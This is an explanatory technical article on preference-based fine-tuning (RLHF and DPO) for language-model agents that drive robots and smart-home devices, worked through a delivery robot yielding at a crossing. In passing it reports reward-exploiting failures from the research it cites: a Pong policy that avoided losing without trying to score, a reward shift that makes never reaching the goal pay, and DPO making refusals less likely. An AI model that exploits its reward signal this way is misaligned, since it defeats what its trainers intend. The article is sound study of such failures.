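# Preference-based fine-tuning of language-model agents that control robots and connected devices

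## Language models that act in the physical world, and how preference training works

Preference-based fine-tuning adjusts a model that can already do a task. Trainers collect pairs of behaviours, label the better one in each pair, and make the model more likely to produce the preferred behaviours. Most people have seen the results in chatbots, where the behaviours are written answers. Researchers also apply the method to models that control physical actions, such as whether a delivery robot waits for a pedestrian or whether a home controller locks the front door at night.

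A *language-model agent* is a system in which a language model, or a model built on one, chooses actions that software or hardware carries out. Many of these agents need to see, so their builders start from a *vision-language model* (VLM), a language model that also takes images as input. Further training on robot or vehicle data turns a VLM into a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), whose output is movement. In every case the trained model serves as a *policy*, the rule that maps what the system observes to what it does. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) defines the wider field by continuous feedback between a system and the physical world. This feedback is the main difference from chat. For example, a robot that rolls forward half a metre changes its own camera view, and perhaps what the people around it do next.

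The two main training methods both rely on a *rater*, which may be a person, a program or another model, to decide which of two behaviours is better. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) first trains a *reward model* to predict how highly raters would value a behaviour, then adjusts the policy by trial and error until its behaviour scores well. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) adjusts the policy directly on the labelled pairs, without a reward model.

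### A robot at a crossing

When a delivery robot nears a crossing as a pedestrian steps towards the kerb, it can stop and wait, slow and pass behind her, or continue. Stopping and passing behind both count as *yielding*, which covers any slowing, stopping or change of path that lets a person go first.

This is an everyday situation for a pavement robot, and current models handle such situations badly. In *SidewalkBench*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) at UCLA and the delivery-robot company Coco Robotics built a simulator of city pavements. It includes 800 scenarios in which the robot's approach triggers one of eight pedestrian behaviours, including crossing the road, with 100 scenarios for each behaviour. They tested nine navigation models, ranging from one with 8 million parameters to a VLA with 7 billion, and nearly all struggled with complex pedestrian behaviour.

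The robot's behaviour at the crossing can be judged on safety and on whether the pedestrian feels able to cross. Safety here means how likely contact is, which depends on distances, speeds and braking, all of which an engineer can measure. The pedestrian's experience is a social question. Suppose the robot continues at walking pace and clears the crossing two seconds before she would have reached its path. It doesn't touch her, but she may well have stopped at the kerb because she could not tell what it was about to do. A robot that brakes hard and stops just short of her feet has yielded, but it has probably frightened her too.

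*Can a mobile robot learn from a pedestrian model* (2025) uses reinforcement learning, that is, trial and error for reward, to train a robot to move around a simulated pedestrian. The pedestrian's behaviour depends on how much risk she perceives, which the simulation represents as a number. A version of the robot that had access to this number during training learned to show its intention through its motion, and the pedestrian then perceived less risk and spent less effort avoiding it. The study used no language model, and nobody supplied preferences. Because the perceived risk is simulated, the result shows what a robot can learn to optimise but not how real pedestrians would feel.

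Liu and colleagues score the pedestrian scenarios mainly on whether the robot completes the task, with social compliance as a separate, additional measure. A preference label does not distinguish the two, because a rater who picks "stop" over "continue" gives the same label whether they were thinking of a collision or of manners.

### What the agent puts out

Zhong, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models*, sort these models by output into eight types, including language, code, trajectories and raw actions. Preference training needs only a coarser division, based on what a rater can look at and compare.

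Some agents write a plan in words or code and leave the movement to other software. Zhong and colleagues name SayCan, PaLM-E and Code as Policies as examples. A preference pair for such an agent is two texts, so this case is the closest to preference training for chat models. The weakness is that the rater judges the written plan, while a lower-level controller sets the distances and speeds.

Other agents choose a named action from a short list. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023) gives an example, though without a language model. A simulated car on a crowded highway has five actions: shift left, shift right, slower, faster and idle. The policies were networks that estimate the value of each action, and the "expert" that answered the queries was another such network with access to the true task. With so few actions, a researcher can read the probability of each one and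 see exactly what training changed.

Movement is harder to fit into a language model, because speeds and joint angles are continuous while a language model chooses from a fixed list of tokens. *10 Open Challenges Steering the Future of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes the usual solution, which is to divide each dimension of movement into 256 bins, using quantiles of the data to limit the effect of outliers. If a robot's forward speed ran from 0 to 1.5 metres per second in equal bins, standing still would be bin 0 and a walking pace of 1.1 would be bin 187. OpenVLA, an open VLA for robot arms, replaces the 256 least-used tokens in its language model's vocabulary with these bins, so it predicts movement the same way it predicts text. More recent VLAs often don't use tokens for movement. *Vision-Language Models Are Joint Denoisers in Robotic Action Generation* (2026) describes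 how these models use features from the vision-language model to guide a separate generator, which produces continuous actions by diffusion or flow, methods that refine random noise into an action over several steps. Raters can't judge either kind of output from the raw numbers, so someone has to turn it into a clip or a drawn path, called a *trajectory*, before anyone can compare it with another.

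Commands to connected devices are function calls with arguments, such as a call that locks the front door or sets a thermostat to 19 degrees. Software agents that call tools produce the same kind of output, and *A Survey on the Optimization of Large Language Model-based Agents* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reviews how trainers build preference pairs for agents of this general type. It lists eleven preference-trained methods. Six take labels at least partly from the environment, such as whether the task succeeded, and four take them at least partly from people. Connected devices make environment labels very easy to collect. A lock can report that it has locked, for example, but that doesn't show whether the resident wanted the door locked while her daughter was still outside.

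For the crossing, and for a resident who tells the house that she is going to bed, the pairs might look like this:

| Output | Better | Worse | What the rater compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written plan | "Wait at the kerb until she has crossed, then go" | "Go now and keep to the right" | Two texts |
| Named action | Stop | Continue | Two words beside a picture of the scene |
| Movement tokens or trajectory | A path that ends a metre before the crossing | A path straight across | Two drawn paths or two clips |
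| Device commands | Lock the door, leave the hall light on | Lock the door, switch off every light | Two lists of calls, or their effects |

*WayTrace* (Patel, Frey and colleagues, 2026) describes a pavement robot with three layers of control. An off-the-shelf VLM reads map directions and camera images and issues one short command, such as "cross the road". A second VLM, on board the robot, draws a ten-point path for that command in the camera image. A motion policy then follows the path while checking for obstacles, and updates the robot's movement five times a second. The path-drawing model was trained with supervised learning, and the motion policy with reinforcement learning in simulation. *WayTrace* did not use preference data at any layer.

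In that system, it matters which layer receives the preference training because the command model is slow to respond. It samples the scene every 2 seconds and takes about 1.3 seconds to produce a command. If a pedestrian moves just after a sample, 3.3 seconds can pass before a command that accounts for the movement arrives. At 1.1 metres per second, the robot travels about 3.6 metres in that time, and only the motion policy can respond to the pedestrian. Preference training on the command model would change which command it issues, but not how far the robot travels before the command arrives.

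### Why recordings leave room for comparisons

Before preference training, these models usually learn by imitation. Training raises the probability that the model assigns to the action the human driver or operator took in each recorded situation.

A recording contains only what happened. In Patel and colleagues' street-level image sequences of people walking, each image came with only the path the walker took, so the model's training data included no alternative paths. This gap is worse at the crossing. If the log shows an operator who continued past the pedestrian without incident, imitation makes "continue" more likely. Nothing in the log shows that stopping would have been better, or that passing behind would have been nearly as good.

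Supervised data, like comparisons, can fill the gap. Patel and colleagues drew 1,900 paths by hand, covering several commands on each of 605 images, then trained a model on them and used it to label 863,000 more samples. The resulting data teaches a model to follow both "take the left fork" and "take the right fork" on the same image. Each path is correct for its command, so the data doesn't rank one above the other as a preference pair would.

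The older argument for comparisons is that people can judge some behaviour that they can't easily demonstrate or score. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, point out that it is hard to demonstrate the motion of an arm with many joints, or an aggressive driving manoeuvre, and hard to give a trajectory a numerical score. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, aim to solve tasks in which people can recognise the right behaviour without being able to perform it. This argument is good for backflips but weaker for the crossing, because a remote operator can stop a delivery robot, and several of the models that Liu and colleagues tested learned from fleets that people steered by remote control. The better reason to use comparisons for yielding is that the recordings don't include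 the alternatives.

Comparisons also provide little information, since a choice between two options carries at most one bit. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, call preference learning on its own very inefficient because it uses yes-or-no answers to estimate a continuous function with many dimensions. They combine it with demonstrations. RLHF similarly starts with imitation and then uses comparisons.

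### Simulated cars and robots came first

Learning from comparisons came to chat models from robotics and simulated control. Sadigh and colleagues showed people pairs of driving trajectories, in scenes with other moving agents, and inferred a reward function from their choices. Their program generated each new pair so that the answer would rule out as many remaining candidate reward functions as possible. In simulated driving, this method learned the desired reward faster than methods that did not select which pairs to show. They then ran a user study.

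Each query in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) shows one traffic situation and two trajectories for the user's car. The reward is a weighted sum of seven hand-written features, including distance to the lane centre, distance to other cars, and speed, so only the seven weights are learned. The researchers prepared about 7,000 queries from 40 situations and 19 plausible reward functions, and they discarded reward functions that favoured a crash before any rater saw a query. This settled much of the safety question in advance, so the remaining comparisons were mostly about driving style.

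Christiano and colleagues replaced the hand-written features with a neural network. Their raters compared pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and took about three to five seconds to choose the better one. On eight simulated robot tasks, training with 700 of these labels nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Contractors labelled six tasks and one researcher labelled the other two. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips in under an hour, using 900 comparisons, and used about 1,300 to teach a car in the Atari game Enduro to keep level with other traffic.

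"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" reports a result that matters for robots. When all the comparisons were collected at the start and never refreshed, the reward model captured only part of the true reward, and the policy exploited what was missing. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which made the rallies very long. The short clips shown to raters would also be a problem for a robot at a pedestrian crossing. A robot moving at 1.1 metres per second covers 2.2 metres in a two-second clip, and a rater might see it slow down without seeing whether the pedestrian crossed.

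None of these systems contained a language model. Researchers then applied the same method to text, for translation, summarisation, story-telling and instruction-following. InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following model, combined supervised fine-tuning with RLHF, and people who train VLAs and other language-model agents now use this combination.

### RLHF step by step

Let $x$ be the policy's full input, such as the camera image and the delivery instruction, and let $y$ be its output. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard pipeline for text, which also works with little change when $y$ is a plan, an action or a string of movement tokens.

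The trainer first uses supervised learning to fine-tune the model on good examples of the task, which for a robot are recordings of driving or operation. A frozen copy of the fine-tuned model becomes the *reference model*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

Next, the model produces two outputs for the same $x$, and a rater marks the better one. The winner is $y_w$ and the loser is $y_l$. At the crossing, $y_w$ might be "stop" and $y_l$ "continue". Christiano and colleagues also let raters call a pair equal, or skip it when they could not compare the clips.

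The reward model then learns to predict the choices. It gives each behaviour a score $r(x,y)$, and the *Bradley-Terry model*, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison, turns two scores into a probability:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "the rater prefers", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If "stop" and "continue" have equal scores, the predicted chance that the rater picks "stop" is 50%. If "stop" leads by 1 point, the chance is 73%, and if it leads by 3 points, 95%. As with chess ratings, the prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. Training lowers the loss $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$, averaged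 over the labelled pairs, which raises the winner's score relative to the loser's.

Raters make mistakes, even on obvious pairs. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, so no predicted preference can exceed 95%. Without an allowance like this, one careless click in favour of driving at a pedestrian could change the scores a lot.

The last step is reinforcement learning. The policy $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, produces new outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (usually proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) changes $\theta$ to raise this quantity:

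$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average score, and the second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only near the kind of behaviour it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring outputs. For example, if the reward model has seen only pairs in which the delivery robot moved at walking pace, its score for a sudden swerve into the road is unreliable.

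This step is also harder for a machine with wheels than for a chat model, which can produce a thousand new answers in minutes without harming anyone. Zhong and colleagues list slow interaction and the effort of resetting the scene as obstacles to reinforcement learning in the real world. Running an untried policy near a kerb is also dangerous.

### DPO

DPO starts from the same objective and removes both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. For any reward function $r$, the policy that maximises the objective has a known form:

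$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

In words, each behaviour keeps its probability under the reference model, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. $Z(x)$ rescales everything so that the probabilities add up to one. Computing $Z(x)$ means summing over every possible output, which is hopeless for a long text or trajectory. But the equation also works backwards, from policy to reward:

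$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same $x$. The awkward term is identical in both and drops out. What remains is a loss that contains nothing except the policy, the reference model and the labelled pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big)\Big]$$

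$$\Delta_w = \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x), \qquad \Delta_l = \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$$

- $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of labelled pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it.
- $x$ is the situation, $y_w$ the preferred behaviour and $y_l$ the other one.
- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy in training gives to behaviour $y$ in situation $x$.
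- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under the frozen reference model.
- $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ are log-ratios, one for each behaviour: the logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model.
- $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss ties the policy to the reference model.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula.

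The cancellation limits which robot data DPO can use, because it holds only when both behaviours are responses to the same $x$. Christiano and colleagues generally compared clips that began in different states, which a separate reward model allows. A DPO pair needs two outputs for the same scene, but a real scene, such as a pedestrian stepping towards the kerb, happens only once. The second output has to come from somewhere else, perhaps a simulator or a second sample from the model on the same recorded image.

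### One pair with numbers

Here $x$ is the crossing, $y_w$ is "stop" and $y_l$ is "continue". The robot has learned from its recordings to drive on, so the reference model gives "stop" a log-probability of -2.0 (about 14%) and "continue" one of -1.0 (about 37%).

Before the first update, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both ratios equal 1 and their logarithms are 0. The loss is therefore $-\log \sigma(0) = \log 2 \approx 0.693$, which corresponds to giving each response in the pair a probability of 1/2 of being the preferred one.

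Suppose an update moves "stop" to -1.5 and "continue" to -1.8, or about 22% and 17%. The log-ratio for "stop" is $-1.5 - (-2.0) = 0.5$. For "continue" it is $-1.8 - (-1.0) = -0.8$. With $\beta = 0.1$:

$$0.1 \times \big(0.5 - (-0.8)\big) = 0.13, \qquad -\log \sigma(0.13) \approx 0.630$$

The loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.630, and "stop" is now the more likely of the two, although a falling loss does not guarantee that outcome in general. The drop is small because $\beta$ is small. Read as a reward model, the new policy gives a probability of $\sigma(0.13)$, or 53%, that the rater prefers stopping, while the label was a definite yes. To reach 90% at this $\beta$, the gap between the two log-ratios would have to grow from 1.3 to about 22. With $\beta = 1$, the same update would have brought the loss down to 0.241. A small $\beta$ therefore lets the policy move far from the reference model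 before the loss flattens out.

Rafailov and colleagues show that the gradient raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with a weight that grows as the policy's implied scores favour the loser. When they removed this weight, the language model could degenerate. In the worked pair, the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.47 after the update, so training on the pair continues at nearly its initial strength.

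The way to compute log-probabilities depends on the agent's output. If the output is a named action that takes up a single token, the model gives its log-probability directly. For a written plan, a device command or a string of movement tokens, the log-probability is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. Diffusion and flow generators have no token probabilities, so DPO on these models needs an approximation.

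*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares RLHF and DPO using evidence from text models. RLHF keeps four models in memory during training and DPO keeps two, so DPO needs less computing power and is more stable. But DPO is more sensitive to wrong labels and does worse on inputs unlike those in its preference pairs. Standard DPO also scores a whole output at once, so one mistake in a long chain of reasoning counts against all of it. For a robot, the equivalent would be a trajectory in which it brakes smoothly, keeps its distance and then edges forward in the last half second. If that trajectory loses the comparison, training lowers the probability of every movement after the two trajectories diverge, including the smooth braking.

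## What theory says about preferences over physical actions

The formula from which Rafailov and colleagues derive DPO, which gives the best policy under the RLHF objective, also predicts how often a trained robot will yield. If the robot at the crossing can only yield or drive on, the rescaling factor $Z(x)$ drops out of the odds:

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{yield})}{\pi^*(\text{drive on})} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{yield})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{drive on})} \times e^{(r_{\text{yield}} - r_{\text{drive on}})/\beta}$$

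The yielding rate after training therefore depends on the rate before training, on the reward gap that the raters' choices imply, and on $\beta$.

### From the raters' agreement to a yielding rate

Suppose raters prefer yielding in 95% of comparisons, or odds of 19 to 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap is then $\ln 19$, about 2.94. Suppose also that the reference model learned from hurried operators and yields only 20% of the time, or odds of 1 to 4. With $\beta = 1$, training multiplies these odds by 19, and the new policy yields about 83% of the time. With the same raters and labels but $\beta = 0.5$, the factor is 19 squared, or 361, and the policy yields about 99% of the time.

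The starting model matters just as much. Each figure below is the yielding rate after ideal training on the same 95% agreement:

| Reference model yields | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 81% | 95% | 99.7% |
| 20% | 52% | 83% | 99% |
| 5% | 19% | 50% | 95% |
| 1% | 4% | 16% | 78% |

All twelve policies in the table have the same training loss, about 0.199, which is the lowest average DPO loss possible when 5% of the labels go the other way. If the raters agreed on every pair, the loss would have no such minimum. It would keep falling as driving on became less likely, and the yielding rate would depend on when training stopped.

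A smaller $\beta$ is an imperfect fix because it amplifies trivial preferences along with important ones. If raters prefer passing on the left in 60% of comparisons and the reference model passes on each side equally often, a policy trained with $\beta = 0.1$ passes on the left 98% of the time.

A 99% yielding rate also doesn't establish how safe the robot is, because it still fails to yield about once in 91 encounters, and the number of resulting injuries depends on speeds and distances that the formula leaves out. The agreement rate measures how consistently people choose one behaviour, not how bad the other one is. Raters might agree just as strongly that the robot should pass behind a pedestrian instead of stopping abruptly, and the reward gap would again be 2.94, although neither behaviour hurts anyone.

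Agreement also mixes the preference the trainer wants with the raters' other habits. Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues (2025), in *One Goal, Many Challenges*, model the observed choices as a blend of a target preference and several biases. In their text experiments, the biases were towards long answers and harmful ones. At the crossing, raters might choose yielding 99% of the time on the merits, but in one comparison out of ten pick whichever clip finishes sooner. The observed agreement would then drop to 89%. With the 20% reference model and $\beta = 1$, the trained policy would yield 67% of the time instead of 96%. Afzali and colleagues can correct for such biases, but they need a small extra dataset for each one, so the trainer must already know which biases to look for.

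Mathematical guarantees for DPO are too weak to establish how often a robot will yield. In *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, Im and Li (2024) prove that, under certain conditions, a model trained for a limited number of steps will rank new pairs correctly with high probability. They count a pair as correct if the preferred answer is more likely, relative to the other answer, than it was under the reference model. If training raised a robot's chance of yielding from 20% to 25%, the pair would count as correct, even though the robot would still drive on three times out of four. The guarantee also covers only new pairs from the same source as the training pairs.

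### One label for a hundred actions

A robot that updates its movement five times a second takes 100 actions during a 20-second crossing. If a rater rejects the whole trajectory, the label doesn't show which of the 100 actions was wrong. Researchers call this the *credit assignment* problem.

Trajectory-level DPO adds up the log-ratios of all the actions:

$$\Delta(\text{trajectory}) = \sum_{t=1}^{100} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

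Here $a_t$ is the action at step $t$ and $s_t$ is what the robot observes then. Every term in the sum has the same weight, so a late lurch also counts against the smooth braking before it. Training can still isolate the lurch if there are many pairs and the lurch occurs alongside different good actions. Smooth braking then appears in winners about as often as in losers, so its updates roughly cancel, while the lurch appears mostly in losers. If every trajectory with a lurch also began with smooth braking, and no others did, training would suppress both.

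Step-level DPO compares two possible next actions after the same history, such as "brake" and "hold speed" when the robot is 1.5 metres from the kerb. The label therefore applies to a single decision. Xiao and colleagues describe step-level and token-level methods for text, where a step is a stage of reasoning. RLHF instead trains a *value model*, which estimates how well things are going at each point, and uses it to spread the final score over the tokens.

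Step-level pairs take a lot of work to collect for a robot. Each pair requires resetting the scene to the same state, which in practice means using a simulator, and one crossing contains 100 decisions to compare. The pairs are also hard to judge. At walking pace the robot moves 22 centimetres between updates, and a rater can't tell whether that movement was a mistake without imagining what comes next.

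Clips of a few seconds are a compromise, and the best length is unclear. In *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2025) trained small control networks, with no language model, on program-labelled segments of 32, 64 and 128 steps. The average safety cost over a set of simulated tasks was 1.06, 0.81 and 0.90 respectively, where 1 is the safety limit. Longer segments clearly helped on one drone task, but on a circling task with a four-legged robot, the cost stayed near 3.8 at every length.

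A trajectory also contains events that the policy didn't choose. Gong and colleagues point out that fine-tuning a chat model usually treats each answer as an isolated decision, while control is a chain of decisions whose errors compound. In a physical scene, other people make some of those decisions. If the robot drives on and a pedestrian happens to stop, the clip shows a quick, smooth crossing. If a rater prefers that clip, training makes the robot more likely to drive on the next time, when the pedestrian may not stop.

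### Judging the decision or the outcome

How much luck matters depends on what people judge when they compare clips. The standard assumption is that they add up the rewards within each clip and tend to prefer the larger total. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people judge *regret* instead, meaning how far the behaviour fell short of the best possible decisions. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

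$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \big(\text{sum of rewards} + V^*(\text{end})\big)$$

where $V^*$ is the total future reward that perfect behaviour would collect from a given state.

Their example compares two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. The first ends just before the car hits the wall. In the second, the car is almost certain to crash at the start but escapes with a scrape. If, for illustration, a crash has a reward of -100, a scrape -5 and everything else 0, the summed reward is 0 for the first clip and -5 for the second. Under the standard assumption, people would therefore favour the clip in which the car is about to crash. Regret gives the opposite ranking. The first car's value falls from 0 to -100, so its regret is 100. The second car's value starts at -5, because a scrape is the best it can do, and it achieves that, so its regret is 0. Most people would surely prefer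 the second clip. The same reasoning applies to a two-second clip that ends while a delivery robot is still rolling towards a pedestrian.

The same work also argues that comparisons of outcomes, if made without error, can't show whether a risk was worth taking. An agent can take a safe action worth 0, or a risky one with an even chance of winning some amount or losing 10. The risky action is better only if the win is worth more than 10. But a rater who judges outcomes and never errs prefers winning to the safe result, and the safe result to losing, whether the win is worth 9 or 11. If the rater's choices are noisy, the trainer can infer something about the sizes of the rewards from the pattern of disagreement, but is then relying on the rater's mistakes. A rater who judges regret would prefer waiting at the kerb to dashing across and getting lucky, as long as dashing had the lower expected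 value.

Summed reward also causes a problem in tasks that end when the robot reaches its goal. Adding the same amount to the reward for every step doesn't change any comparison between clips of equal length, but it can turn a penalty of 1 per step into a bonus of 1 per step. The robot would then earn the most reward by never reaching its goal. Knox and colleagues report that this problem arose dramatically in their experiments.

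They also tested the two theories on people. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk learned a grid game about a delivery van, with rewards expressed in dollars, and then compared short clips of the van. After removing participants who seemed not to understand the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The regret model predicted held-out choices with a loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. The regret model typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 57%, and summed reward gave it about 54%. Regret fits better, but neither model predicts individual choices well. The game was small and fully predictable, and the participants had learned its reward function beforehand.

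The regret model assumes that raters can recognise the best decision and that they prefer a good decision with a bad result to a bad decision with a lucky result. The researchers suspect that people can judge by the decision or by the result, depending on their training and how the interface presents the question. Instructions to raters could therefore matter a good deal. For example, asking "Which robot made the better decisions?" may produce different labels for the same clips than asking "Which crossing went better?"

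The choice of theory also changes what the trained model represents. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) observes that many systems interpret human preferences as summed reward. If people judge regret instead, the "reward model" has learned how good each action is compared with the best available one. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) uses the regret view to train the policy directly. In the setting that RLHF uses, the advantage of an action is proportional to the log-ratio between the best policy and the reference model. The resulting loss uses almost the same sum as the trajectory formula above, with an optional discount for later steps, but justifying it this way requires raters who judge decisions.

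### Rare dangers and the price of delay

Even a rater with perfect judgement can label only the scenes they see. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van in one crossing out of 10,000. A random set of 10,000 pairs will contain one such scene on average, and there is a 37% chance that it contains none. If the policy gets that one pair badly wrong, with a loss of 5, the average loss rises by 0.0005, which is too little for the trainer to notice.

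Trainers can add dangerous scenes from a simulator, but they then decide how common danger is in the data. They should also keep pairs in which both behaviours are bad. When Gong and colleagues removed every pair in which the preferred segment or both segments were unsafe, average cost over eight simulated tasks rose from 0.81 to 1.77 and reward fell from 0.41 to 0.05. Learning which of two bad outcomes is less bad evidently helps. However, their data contained many unsafe segments, about 80% in one task with a strict limit, while the logs of a working delivery fleet would contain very few.

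A single reward also determines how much risk of injury is acceptable to avoid a given delay. Suppose the reward model subtracts 1 point per second of waiting and 10,000 points for hitting someone, and waiting at a crossing takes 10 seconds. Driving on then has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of hitting someone is below one in a thousand. If a new batch of impatient raters doubles the penalty for waiting, the acceptable risk doubles too, even though nobody decided that it should and the raters meant only that the robot was slow.

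### A separate limit on harm

Constrained training uses a reward for doing the task and a separate cost that measures harm. The trainer looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost stays below a limit $d$. The usual method subtracts a penalty, $\nu \times (\text{cost} - d)$, from the reward. Training raises $\nu$ while the policy exceeds the limit and lowers it when the policy is well below the limit. If $\nu$ were fixed, this would again be a single reward with a fixed exchange rate between task performance and harm. Because $\nu$ adjusts, the trainer chooses how much harm to allow, and the exchange rate follows from that choice.

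PreSa, a method proposed by Gong and colleagues, uses pairwise preferences about task performance and a separate safe-or-unsafe label for every segment. It trains the policy directly, without a reward model or a cost model. PreSa limits harm only indirectly. It requires the policy's own probabilities to separate safe segments from unsafe ones to a chosen standard, on the reasoning that a policy that gives unsafe segments low probability will seldom produce them. A stricter standard made behaviour safer. On one drone task, cost fell from 2.21 to 0.72 while reward dropped only from 0.60 to 0.54.

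The researchers also collected labels from people for two simulated driving tasks, an intersection and a U-turn. Evaluators who did not know which method had produced a trajectory judged 85% of PreSa's driving safe, compared with 77% for a policy trained on one overall preference per pair. Both rates are far too low for real roads. The difference favours separate labels, but the evidence is weak. The test used 10 trajectories for each of three training runs, so the gap amounts to perhaps five trajectories out of 60. PreSa also received three labels per pair where the other policy received one, and the extra information alone might explain the difference.

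A limit on expected cost can also leave serious problems unresolved. It applies to the average, so a delivery fleet could meet a limit of one contact per 10,000 crossings while every contact involved a wheelchair user at the same badly designed kerb. It covers only labelled harms. Training may also fail to meet the limit. With labels generated from the true costs, PreSa exceeded it on 7 of 38 simulated tasks, in one case by nearly six times.

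Gong and colleagues do prove a bound for their safety score. With probability at least $1 - \tau$, the score on new segments differs from the score on the $N$ training segments by at most

$$2\mathfrak{R}_N + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\tau)}{2N}}$$

where $\mathfrak{R}_N$ measures how flexible the class of policies is. They conclude that a policy which looks safe on the dataset will remain safe when deployed. That goes too far. The proof assumes that new segments come from the same distribution as the old ones, whereas a deployed policy creates its own segments, and a robot that has learned to brake earlier will meet different situations from the robot that collected the data. The numbers are coarse as well. For 20,000 segments and 95% confidence, the second term alone is about 0.01, far too large to say anything about an event that happens once in 10,000 crossings.

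### Behaviours that no pair contains

The worked example allowed two behaviours, but a real robot has many more. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, show what can go wrong with just three. The reference model gives the first two actions a probability of 0.5 each and the third a probability of 0. The dataset holds one pair, in which the first action beats the second. If $a$ and $b$ are the trained probabilities of those two actions, the DPO loss is

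$$\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

This reaches its minimum when $b = 0$, whatever the value of $a$. A policy that takes the first action 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time therefore has the minimum loss. At the crossing, the pair might be stopping (preferred) and driving on (rejected), while the third action is swerving into the road.

The example proves that the loss permits such a policy, but not that training will produce one. To test whether it does, Xu and colleagues trained small networks on an artificial problem with eight prompts and eight possible responses. DPO raised the probability of one response from 0.11 to 0.23, even though that response was missing from the preference data.

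The proposed solution is RLHF with PPO. In the three-action case, the RLHF objective rules out the third action because its reference probability is zero, and zero multiplied by any reward is still zero. More generally, PPO generates new behaviours during training and penalises them for departing from the reference model, even if no rater has seen them. The learned reward model can still overrate an unfamiliar action, so the penalty only reduces the problem. It also gives little protection if the reference model already tends to swerve. A robot near a kerb would need to try these new behaviours in a simulator.

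Trainers who keep using DPO can broaden the data with pairs in which swerving is the rejected option. If the model chooses among five named actions, they can also check all five probabilities after training to see whether a strange action has become more likely. Trajectories are too numerous to list, so the best available check is to sample many and inspect them.

### When the preferred behaviour becomes less likely too

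DPO can also reduce the probability of the behaviour that the raters chose. The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so it falls if both behaviours become less likely, provided the rejected one falls further. Recall the pair in which the reference model gave "stop" a log-probability of -2.0 and "continue" one of -1.0. Suppose an update moves them to -2.5 and -3.0. With $\beta = 0.1$,

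$$0.1 \times \big(-0.5 - (-2.0)\big) = 0.15, \qquad -\log \sigma(0.15) \approx 0.621$$

That is lower than the 0.630 from the earlier update, which made stopping more likely. This update reduced the probability of stopping from 14% to 8% and raised the total probability of behaviours outside the pair from 50% to about 87%.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this *likelihood displacement* and finds it in language models. In the worst cases, probability moved from the preferred answer to answers with the opposite meaning, so training a model to refuse unsafe requests could make it less likely to refuse. The risk is greatest when the two answers in a pair are similar. *Unintentional Unalignment* proposes scoring each pair by how alike the model's internal representations of the two answers are, then filtering out the riskiest pairs. This prevented the damage in the refusal experiments.

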